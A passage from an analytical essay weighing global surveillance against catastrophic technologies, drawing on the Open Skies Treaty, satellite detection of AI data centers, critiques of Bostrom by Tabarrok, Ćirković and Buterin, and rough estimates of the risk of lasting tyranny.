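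Members' main way to punish a violation was to restrict flights in return. *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* (Davis) describes how one such dispute grew. After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognized two breakaway Georgian regions as independent countries. The treaty forbids flights within 10 kilometers of the border of a nonmember, so from 2010 Russia banned flights along its border with the two regions. Georgia, which considers both regions its own, banned Russian flights in 2012. The dispute kept the members from agreeing on flight quotas for 2018, and no regular quota flights took place that year.

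In 2014 Russia limited Open Skies Treaty flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometers each. The United States responded in 2017 by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii, and Russia then closed some airfields to American planes. In May 2020 the United States announced that it was leaving the treaty, citing Russian violations, and it left that November. Many of its allies shared the complaints about Russia but regretted the decision.

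The American withdrawal exposed a weakness in sharing the data. Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* describes how Russia, which could no longer fly over the United States, feared that NATO countries would keep photographing Russia and pass the pictures to Washington. It demanded a legally binding promise that they would not share them. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking, and Russia left in December 2021. It launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine about two months later. Satellite images of the Russian troops near the border were already public, so more flights would probably not have prevented the war.

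The treaty still has 32 members, but almost a third of its flights had been over Russia and Belarus. The United States lost little by leaving because it had excellent satellites, even though it had made nearly three times as many flights over Russia as Russia had made over it. Small European countries lost much more because they had no comparable way to observe Russia themselves.

The Open Skies Treaty worked for almost two decades, and no member used it to dominate the others. But it needed the most cooperation when relations were worst, and its two most important members, the United States and Russia, could each leave with six months' notice.

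### Data centers and laboratories

Rival powers could watch each other's AI projects in a similar way. Scher and colleagues pair their proposed US–China council with independent checks, so that each country could verify for itself that the other was complying. Each would use its intelligence agencies to look for chips abroad and its police to look for them at home. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, six of which would use satellites to find hidden computing facilities.

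Satellites are good at finding big construction projects. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, states could within a year use ordinary images to spot new data centers and infrared images to spot those in use, which may stay at a nearly constant temperature all day. But the images are unlikely to show whether a data center runs AI, and may not distinguish it from a factory. Baker and colleagues therefore expect satellite images to work best alongside inspections of suspicious sites.

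Small clusters are much harder to detect. A hundred thousand H100 chips use about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Sixteen of them, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, use about 20 kilowatts, far less than a typical supermarket.

Private groups can also do some of the monitoring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the research group's public database, built from satellite images, building permits and other open sources. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* cites Epoch's own estimate that in November 2025 the database covered about 15 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Permits are easier to find in open societies, so this kind of monitoring reveals more about the United States than about China.

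To check that a rival is obeying a ban on AI research, a state would need spies, hackers or inspectors inside the rival's laboratories. A spy who reads a company's code to see whether it breaks the rules can also steal it. If both sides did this, each might learn the other's best methods, and the monitoring would then speed up the research it was meant to limit.

Biology laboratories are even harder to watch from outside. The Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments understood its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits ended within a few years because the three countries couldn't agree on access to military laboratories.

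### Countries that are watched but can't watch back

Very few states could afford to monitor the whole world. American intelligence agencies spend roughly $100 billion a year, more than the economic output of most countries. If five powers could each watch everyone, the other 188 or so members of the United Nations could not properly watch any of the five in return.

Commercial satellites narrow this gap. The best commercial pictures are about as sharp as Open Skies allowed, and a small country can buy them without building its own satellites. But the governments of the countries where the sellers are based can restrict access. In March 2025, while Ukraine was fighting for its survival, the United States cut off the country's access to commercial satellite images bought through an American government program. The cutoff was part of a wider suspension of intelligence sharing that lasted several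 days.

Five watchers are safer than one in some ways, because rivals can expose each other's false accusations and a small country can ask one power for evidence against another. But privacy depends on all five governments not abusing what they learn. At the 10 percent risk assumed earlier for each key holder, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one did.

Reciprocal monitoring benefits the great powers most. When each side can detect the other's cheating in time to respond, neither can secretly gain a decisive lead. But this equality would do little to reassure them if the monitoring revealed enough about their missile forces to make a first strike look safe.

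### Every state policing its own people

Satellites can't stop one person with a pathogen, so states would have to police their own populations closely and convince one another that they were doing it well enough.

Countries could try to prove that their police catch plots by letting foreign agents stage fake ones and counting how many the police caught. Under the earlier assumptions about a civilization-destroying weapon, the police could miss only about 1.2 attempts in a million. To be 95 percent confident that a country met this standard, the testers would need to stage about 2.5 million fake plots, and the police would have to catch every one. For a weapon that could destroy only a city, where missing one attempt in a thousand might be tolerable, about 3,000 tests would be enough if the police missed none. That is still a lot of fake plots, and police who recognized them could pass every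 test and still miss the real ones.

The alternative is to let foreign governments see the domestic monitoring data. Several governments would then be monitoring every citizen, who couldn't vote most of them out. Those governments could also help each other get around their own laws. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that in 2007 Britain agreed to let the US National Security Agency keep and analyze the phone numbers and email addresses of British people whom it wasn't targeting.

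Even bitter rivals may cooperate against dissidents. In the 1970s the military governments of Chile, Argentina and several neighbors shared intelligence on one another's exiles and helped kidnap and kill them, in a campaign called Operation Condor. Chile and Argentina nearly went to war over islands in 1978, while the campaign was under way. Brin's strategy of setting elites against each other protects a person only when the elites disagree about that person.

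### What survives of exit and competition

Reciprocal monitoring would preserve much more competition between states than a single world operator would. Countries would keep their own armies, laws and economies, so a badly run country could still fall behind, and its citizens could see that people elsewhere lived better. Some people could still escape to another country. Russia has sheltered Edward Snowden, who exposed American surveillance, since 2013, though it would be unlikely to shelter a Russian who had exposed Russian surveillance.

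But if every state had to watch its people closely enough to stop a lone attacker, people who emigrated to escape a cruel government would still be monitored. They might reasonably prefer a country with independent courts and strict limits on the data, but no country could offer them a life without surveillance, because its neighbors would consider that too dangerous. The pressure to match other countries' policing would remove one of the main choices that competition between states now gives people.

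States would also find it harder to leave. The United States and Russia could quit Open Skies without much risk, because nobody thought that ending the flights would lead to catastrophe. In an offense-dominant world, other countries would probably treat a withdrawal as preparation for an attack, and the attacker could need less time than the six months' notice. A great power might still be able to leave, since it could threaten to retaliate, but a small country could expect sanctions or an invasion.

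Reciprocity can also weaken while everyone still follows the rules. Even if all sides own similar satellites, the one with the best AI could learn far more from the same pictures. If two powers started out equally able to interpret what they collect, and one improved by 50 percent a year and the other by 20 percent, the first would be about nine times as capable after ten years. The second would still have all its satellites and its full quota of flights, but it might no longer notice what its rival was doing in time to stop it.

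## Whether the protection is worth the risk of lasting tyranny

Every way of sharing control over a monitoring system leaves some chance that one party will end up running it alone. Building the system makes sense only if the protection is worth that chance. In symbols, monitoring is worth building if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *C* > (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *T*

Here *p*₀ is the chance of catastrophe without monitoring, *p*₁ is the chance with it, and *C* is the harm a catastrophe would do. The chance of being locked into a tyranny is *q*₀ without monitoring and *q*₁ with it, and *T* is the harm that tyranny would do.

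For example, if monitoring cut the chance of catastrophe over the next century from 10 to 2 percent, and raised the chance of a permanent tyranny from 1 to 5 percent, it would remove eight points of one risk and add four points of the other. It would be worth building unless the tyranny were more than twice as bad as the catastrophe. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones.)

Death counts allow a rough comparison of the two harms. A catastrophe that just met Bostrom's definition of devastation would kill about 1.2 billion people today. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* estimates that totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in less than a century. At 100 million a century, a tyranny would take about 1,200 years to kill as many people as the catastrophe. But that rate comes from regimes that never ruled the whole world, and death counts leave out the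 billions who would live in fear.

Whether humanity could recover matters more. Survivors of a catastrophe that killed 15 percent of humanity could probably rebuild, but a locked-in tyranny would by definition be nearly impossible to escape. 80,000 Hours thinks such a regime could be as bad as extinction or worse. On that view, *T* is far larger than *C* for a catastrophe people can recover from, and at least as large as *C* for extinction. Monitoring is therefore much easier to justify against weapons that could kill everyone than against ones that could kill a billion people.

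The inequality leaves out how monitoring would change daily life even if nobody misused it. Bostrom expects that people who knew they were always being recorded might become more guarded and conventional. He also lists benefits, including less crime, milder punishments and more trust between strangers. Either the harms or the benefits could be large enough to change a close result.

### How the risks add up over time

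If a monitoring system has a 0.5 percent chance each year of being captured by a would-be tyrant, the chance of capture is about 10 percent over 20 years and 39 percent over 100. The risk therefore depends heavily on how long the system has to run, which depends on how long the danger lasts. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. One would open if somebody discovered an easy way to build a nuclear bomb, and it would close when protection against the explosions became affordable. If no protection is possible, which he thinks may be true of nuclear weapons, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

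The table assumes that, while the world is vulnerable, the annual chance of catastrophe is 1 percent without monitoring and 0.1 percent with it. For simplicity, it also assumes no risk of tyranny without monitoring.

| Vulnerability lasts | Monitoring lasts | Fall in chance of catastrophe | Chance of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 20 years | 16 points | 10% |
| 20 years | 100 years | 16 points | 39% |
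| 100 years | 100 years | 54 points | 39% |

If every capture led to permanent tyranny, and tyranny were exactly as bad as catastrophe, monitoring would be worth the risk in the first and third cases but not in the second. The worst arrangement is a system that outlasts the danger it was built to prevent. An expiry date would help only if people let the system lapse, and the fight over Section 702 suggests that they often won't.

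Not every capture would be permanent. If one in five captures were, the 39 percent chance of capture would mean about an 8 percent chance of lock-in, and monitoring would be worth it even in the second case. But a world that stayed vulnerable forever would need a system whose yearly risk of capture kept falling. At a constant 0.5 percent a year, the chance of capture would pass 99 percent within a thousand years.

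### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom thinks it could be fatal to wait for a specific danger before building a monitoring system, even though waiting would shorten the time it runs, because the system would take a long time to build and there might be little warning. International agreement could take even longer. During the Cold War, decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, although both superpowers accepted that nuclear war might destroy them and scrapping most of their warheads could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. With a new danger, governments might be unable to explain why they needed an agreement without teaching people how to build the weapon.

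His compromise, a system built early and kept on standby, risks turnkey totalitarianism. He illustrates this by quoting Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect that limit for many years. But Sanchez warned that "such an architecture of surveillance, once established, would be difficult to dismantle", and that later officials could turn it against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgment.

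A standby system is hard to make both fast and safe. If its builders can switch it on within hours, the leader of a coup can too. Designers could slow it down, for instance by keeping the sensors in warehouses until several governments agreed to install them, but then it would start too late for the emergencies that justify having it. A system that had never run at full strength might also not work. To protect against the worst weapons, it would have to miss no more than about one attempt in a million, and complicated systems are rarely that reliable when first used.

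Bostrom also argues that building a monitoring system early could make tyranny less likely. A well-meant project begun in calm times might pre-empt a more dangerous one that frightened governments would otherwise start in a crisis. If the early system has a risk *e* of leading to tyranny, a crisis-built system has a risk *r*, and the chance of such a crisis is *k*, building early lowers the risk of tyranny only if *e* is less than *k* × *r*. For example, if *e* is 10 percent and *r* is 30 percent, the chance of a crisis must exceed one in three. Even then, building early helps only if governments stay within the early system's limits during a crisis.

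American history gives some reason to doubt that a careful surveillance system would prevent a riskier one. In 1978, after a Senate committee exposed years of illegal spying, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required court orders for wiretaps on suspected foreign agents in the United States. This was the kind of careful system Bostrom has in mind. Yet weeks after September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some calls and emails without those orders. The act didn't prevent this program, but it may have shortened it by giving critics a legal standard to cite when newspapers exposed it. The government brought the interceptions under the court's authority in 2007.

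In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) support part of the timing argument. They think rapid progress on global AI rules may be possible only after a crisis, just as the Chernobyl disaster led to international nuclear safety norms and the 2007–08 financial crisis led to stricter rules for banks. Their case studies suggest that rules made after a crisis work best when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. They want governments to draft treaties now, agree on red lines, and give AI safety institutes crisis powers with triggers set in advance.

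This is good advice, but it doesn't require anyone to put cameras in homes. Governments can prepare laws, safeguards and trained staff at much less risk than a dormant surveillance network would carry. The historical examples are also limited, because the world survived each crisis and could learn from it. Nuclear bombs that were easy to make might destroy a few cities first and so give a warning, but a pathogen that could kill billions might spread without one.

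### Whether an antidote would come in time

Some critics deny that surveillance is the best protection. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok objects that Bostrom's urn treats each invention separately, even though inventions change how dangerous other inventions are. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could each make an engineered pathogen much less deadly, and if such an antidote came first, the pathogen would never be a black ball.

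Tabarrok argues that people should therefore draw from the urn faster and take more inventions at a time. If an urn holds ten inventions, including a weapon and its antidote, drawing one at a time at random gives a 50 percent chance that the weapon comes before the antidote. Drawing two at a time lowers that chance to 44 percent, because the weapon and antidote sometimes arrive together, and drawing five at a time lowers it to 28 percent. Speed also helps. If each year between weapon and antidote carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, cutting the gap from 20 years to 10 lowers the total risk from 18 percent to just under 10 percent.

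The mathematics is right, but it assumes that every weapon has an antidote. Tabarrok infers this from the premise that a civilization with all possible technology would be safe, and much of the dispute is about whether that premise is true. He also estimates that there is at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones, which would leave plenty of candidate antidotes. But a huge number of useful inventions doesn't guarantee that any of them can stop a particular weapon.

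Faster research also doesn't speed up every step of getting a defense to people. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but testing, manufacturing and approval took until December, and most of the world waited longer. An attacker doesn't need trials or approval, so if invention speeds up and delivery doesn't, the dangerous gap between attack and defense may hardly shrink.

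Tabarrok is more convincing about rules that only cautious people obey. If governments banned a cheaper way to enrich uranium with lasers, companies such as GE and Hitachi would stop using it for power stations, while a country that wanted a bomb would carry on. Such a ban could slow peaceful uses more than dangerous ones. This is a good argument against unverified bans, but also an argument for verification.

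### Whether a world authority would add more danger than it removed

Tabarrok also argues that a global surveillance state would probably raise the total risk of catastrophe. The events that have come closest to Bostrom's 15 percent threshold were conquests, massacres and famines caused by states. By 80,000 Hours' count, the Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. A world authority would have the power to do the same everywhere. It would also rely on AI that could see nearly everything people did and call out armed police, and losing control of that system would be frightening.

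He also expects such a state to suppress inventions that might strengthen its domestic rivals, including antidotes, and to look for new weapons to keep its lead. The first prediction is plausible, since a ruler has more to fear from new sources of wealth and power than from stagnation. The second is weaker, because a government with no foreign enemies would have less use for new weapons than countries in an arms race.

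Tabarrok's most important point is that being able to solve a problem doesn't give a government a reason to solve it. Many states could reduce pollution within their own borders but subsidize fossil fuels instead, because the beneficiaries are organized and the victims are not. A world government could likewise prevent catastrophes well for a generation and then neglect the job. A commenter replying to Tabarrok points out that Bostrom discusses the dangers of surveillance himself and never calls surveillance a cure for everything. The reply is fair to Bostrom, but it doesn't explain what would keep the authority from abusing its power or neglecting its duties.

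The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government couldn't move somewhere else, and that voters would find its politics even harder to follow than national politics. The institute is libertarian and would probably oppose a much weaker body too, but the point about having nowhere else to move holds whatever one's politics.

Critics also doubt that the world would ever agree to such a system democratically. Everyone would bear the burden every day, while each person would benefit only slightly. If there were a 0.1 percent chance each year of a catastrophe that killed 15 percent of humanity, someone with 40 years left to live would have about a 0.6 percent chance of dying in one. That is somewhat less than an American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident, and few Americans would wear a camera for life to avoid that risk.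 About half the world's countries are autocracies, according to figures cited by 80,000 Hours, so even if voters in every democracy approved the system, governments that don't answer to voters would still have to agree to it.

Public opinion could change quickly after an attack, and Bostrom expects overwhelming support for surveillance after a few cities are destroyed. But people would then be agreeing to it in the sort of crisis that he fears would produce a badly designed system.

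### Whether repression would create more attackers

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković questions the assumption that the number of people willing to destroy civilization is fixed. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of the people who would destroy civilization. Stricter surveillance could then create more of them, which would seem to justify even stricter surveillance.

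If surveillance leads more people to attempt attacks, how much that matters depends on how well the system works. A system that stopped half of all attempts but doubled the number of people who tried would achieve nothing. If it missed only one attempt in a million, doubling the number of attackers from 8,200 to 16,400 would raise the chance of a successful attack from about 0.8 to 1.6 percent, still far lower than with no surveillance. The increase in attempts is therefore a serious objection to mediocre mass surveillance but a minor one to a nearly perfect system, if anyone could build one.

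A novel also isn't evidence that repression makes people want to end the world. The study of communist Poland mentioned earlier found that heavier surveillance led to more protest but less sabotage. Anger at a government is common, but a wish to destroy humanity is extremely rare, and nobody has measured how often the first leads to the second.

Ćirković would like researchers to map possible technologies in advance, so that governments can identify the civilization-destroying ones, which Bostrom calls black balls, and avoid developing them. He compares this to a mechanic who can find a fault without checking every part of a car. Some mapping is worthwhile because it could show which materials to track and which defenses to fund. But a good map would also help attackers, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself increase risk in this way. Someone would still have to stop people from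 developing the technologies marked as dangerous. Ćirković offers his ideas as additions to Bostrom's and accepts that, in an unlucky world, the High-tech Panopticon might be necessary.

### Defense and resilience

*d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) offers a more developed alternative to surveillance. The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to speed up technology in general but favor the kinds that protect more than they harm. Defenses against pathogens, for instance, include cleaner indoor air, better masks, early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines.

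Unlike monitoring, resilience reduces the harm of an attack as well as the chance of one. If clean air and good masks cut the deaths from a pandemic by two-thirds, they would be worth as much in the expected-loss comparison as preventing two pandemics out of three. They would add almost nothing to the risk of tyranny, because air filters and masks don't collect information about people. They would also make monitoring harder to justify. In the opening example, monitoring was worth building unless tyranny was more than twice as bad as catastrophe. With only a third of the harm left to prevent, monitoring would not be worth building if tyranny were more than two-thirds as bad as the original catastrophe.

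Defense has limits too, and it might never work against some weapons, such as a nuclear bomb that is easy to build. Scher and colleagues argue that even where defense wins in the long run, attackers may have the advantage for a while, for example until programmers have repaired all the software that AI has learned to attack. 80,000 Hours notes that protective tools can help the wrong people, since encryption hides criminals as well as dissidents, and strong cybersecurity could protect a tyrant's AI project from foreign sabotage.

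*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* raises the problem that d/acc depends on engineers choosing defensive work, and on other people admiring them for it, for generations after Buterin and his followers are dead. Other work will often bring more profit or military advantage. Governments could pay for defensive technology, which would make it less dependent on admiration, but they can't easily stop everyone else from building weapons.

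Besides defense, Buterin suggests a "soft pause" for an AI emergency, which could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer ones, would need new signatures from three international bodies each week to keep running. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could punish a single country or company by switching off its chips, which is the most tempting abuse of such a system. However, one of the three bodies could still threaten to shut everyone down.

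### Would halting AI be less authoritarian than continuing?

Scher and colleagues claim that the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk" than their treaty to halt superintelligence development, because without the treaty a private company might leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. But earlier in 2025, Barnett and Scher, who both worked on the treaty, gave a halt and today's light regulation the same rating for lock-in, so the claim needs testing.

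Superintelligence can make someone a permanent dictator only if a developer builds it, it obeys its owners, and they use it to take power. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a developer builds it. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to make superintelligence obey, so a 20 percent chance that it obeys seems generous. If there is a 25 percent chance that its owners would then use it to take power, the risk of tyranny on the present course is 4 percent.

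A 40-year treaty with a 0.5 percent chance of capture each year would have an 18 percent chance of capture over its lifetime. If one capture in five became permanent, the risk of tyranny would be 3.6 percent, about the same as on the present course. But if superintelligence had an 80 percent chance of obeying its owners, the present course would carry a 16 percent risk, and the treaty would look far safer. The claim that the treaty is safer is therefore most convincing to people who are more optimistic about controlling AI than Scher and colleagues are.

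But their case for the treaty doesn't depend on this claim. On the pessimistic numbers, there is a 64 percent chance that someone builds a superintelligence that doesn't obey, and preventing that could justify a considerable risk of tyranny.

The calculation leaves out two effects of a halt. A halt would withhold the technology most likely to make a dictatorship permanent, so the estimate that one capture in five would lead to lasting tyranny may be too high. But a halt would only postpone the danger from an obedient superintelligence. If the halt ended with the United States and China in control of the first one, a small group might still gain permanent power. The treaty would reduce that risk only if governments used the extra time to set up better controls, as Scher and colleagues hope they would.

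### Putting numbers on permanent tyranny

Bryan Caplan has given the best-known estimates of the risk. Writing on Econlib (2008), he put the chance that a world totalitarian government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand at 5 percent. 80,000 Hours also quotes his estimates under particular conditions:

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
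| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan says these figures involve guesswork. They rest on his argument, described earlier and summarized on Econlib (2005), that contact with freer countries weakens the faith of a regime's future leaders. Under a world government there would be no freer countries, so his estimate is 250 times as high if the number of countries falls to one.

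His numbers don't settle the case against a world government, however. Spread evenly over a thousand years, a 25 percent risk is about 3 percent a century. If monitoring cut the risk of catastrophe by 8 points, as in the opening example, it would still be worth it unless tyranny were nearly three times as bad as catastrophe. Caplan could reply that tyranny is much worse than that, or that the risk of catastrophe is much lower. His figures are from 2008, and AI may since have made it easier to keep successors loyal or to rule without them.

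80,000 Hours estimates the risk of lasting tyranny over roughly the next century at about 0.3 percent. It multiplies a 25 percent chance that technology makes it possible for a regime to entrench itself, a 25 percent chance that someone then tries, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds. The chance of success is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. A captured global monitoring system could remove much of that resistance. If it raised the chance of success to 50 percent, the total would be about 3 percent, close to the figure that Caplan's highest estimate implies. Both figures are guesses, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

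### The assumptions that divide the two sides

Defenders and critics of monitoring mostly want to avoid the same two disasters. They reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions:

| Question | Assumption that favors monitoring | Assumption that favors the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Can defense catch up? | Perhaps never, for some weapons | Yes, if research moves fast enough |
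| How much warning will there be? | Days or hours | Enough to prepare |
| What would governments do in a crisis? | Build something worse in a hurry | Misuse whatever already exists |
| How lasting is a captured system? | People could probably recover control | Perhaps permanent |
| What is the risk of tyranny without monitoring? | Already high, because of AI | Low while many countries exist |

Whether people could recover control probably matters most for a system that outlives its purpose. In the earlier case, where the vulnerability lasts 20 years and the monitoring lasts 100, if tyranny is as bad as catastrophe, a system is worth building only if fewer than about 41 percent of captures become permanent. If tyranny is ten times as bad, the limit falls to about 4 percent, or about 17 percent if the system really ends after 20 years.

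People who disagree about complete surveillance can still agree on narrower measures. Bostrom suggests starting with steps such as tracking key biological materials and protecting whistleblowers. Tabarrok accepts that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and thinks moderate policing of other risky technologies could also help.

Each layer of monitoring should be judged by what it adds to the others. Suppose that narrow measures could achieve two of the eight points of protection in the opening example while adding only 0.1 points of tyranny risk. They would be worth having unless tyranny were more than 20 times as bad as catastrophe. Moving from there to complete surveillance would add six more points of protection and 3.9 of tyranny risk, which would be worth it only if tyranny were less than about one and a half times as bad as catastrophe. Bostrom replies that narrow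 measures protect against only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a time.
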